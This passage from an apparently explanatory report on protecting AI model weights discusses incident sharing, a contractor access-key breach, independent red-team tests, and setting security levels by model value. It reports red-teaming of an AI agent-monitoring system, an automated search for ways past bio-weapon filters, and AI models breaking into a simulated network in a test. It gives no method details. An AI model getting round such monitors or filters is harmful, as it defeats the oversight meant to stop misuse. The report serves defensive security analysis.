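| Which defences held? | An alert before any request for the weights |

Recording the least ability an intrusion required takes very little effort, and it prevents the common mistake of assuming that an attacker who used simple tools was probably a criminal. It also gives later investigators an estimate to revise when new evidence arrives. That estimate has to allow for outside help, because an intruder with a good AI model may need much less skill than the attack suggests. The record can cover only intrusions that somebody detected.

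Sharing incident data would help AI companies recognise when separate attacks belong to one campaign. When a criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, each company could see only its own case. Pooling even basic facts, such as the time, the server addresses and the defence that failed, would have let them see that the attacks were connected. Some of the most useful facts don't depend on knowing who the attacker was. In April 2026, according to rud.is, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an access key. They could reach models including the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Another developer could learn from that two-week delay without knowing anything about the contractors.

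The law already requires some reporting. OpenAI wrote its framework partly to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and it checks each incident against the reporting rules that apply. But a report to a regulator may not reach other developers, and a break-in the company considers minor may not qualify. Publishing an attacker's technical traces also makes it possible for forgers to copy them.

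A company can test its defences without knowing who has attacked it so far. It can hire a team to try to steal its weights, give the team the people, time and starting access of an OC3 operation, and see how far it gets. Under its 2025 standard, Anthropic expected regular, independent tests by expert attackers, and OpenAI lists similar tests among its own checks. In one such test, according to rud.is, a staff member of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August.

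AI could make such tests much cheaper. In October 2026 Anthropic reported on an automated system that searches for ways around the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. On 24 combinations of question and filter, it beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks or months. Company networks are a different target, but AI models broke into a simulated network in the British test, which suggests that the approach could work there too.

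Even if ten independent test attacks all fail, the true chance of success per attack could be as high as 26%, since at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. It would take about 100 attacks, all failing, to lower that figure to 3%. The calculation also assumes that the testers are as good as the real attackers. No hired team can bribe staff, threaten their relatives or tamper with hardware in a factory, so tests are much better evidence for SL3 than for SL5.

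The most important remedy is to set the security level by the value of what the company is protecting. A model that could automate AI research would attract the most capable states, whether or not a state hacker had ever appeared in the company's logs. Anthropic's current recommendations mostly follow this logic, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. The weights' value to a thief also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. According to rud.is's summary of its August report, Anthropic expected theft to become more attractive as it closed other routes to its models' capabilities, for example by checking customers' identities and making the models harder to distill.

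The weakness is that the same company estimates the value and pays for the protection. A company racing its rivals has an interest in deciding that its model is not yet dangerous enough to need SL4. Outside reviewers could challenge that judgement with better evidence than they would have about an unknown intruder, because they could test the model.

Even a company that accepts the higher security level may not reach it in time. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments with extreme security practices, though without the matching physical protection, and it planned to start running some models in isolation soon. It thinks its models could automate or dramatically speed up AI research as soon as early 2027. It aims to complete a general hardening of its internal systems by 1 July 2027.
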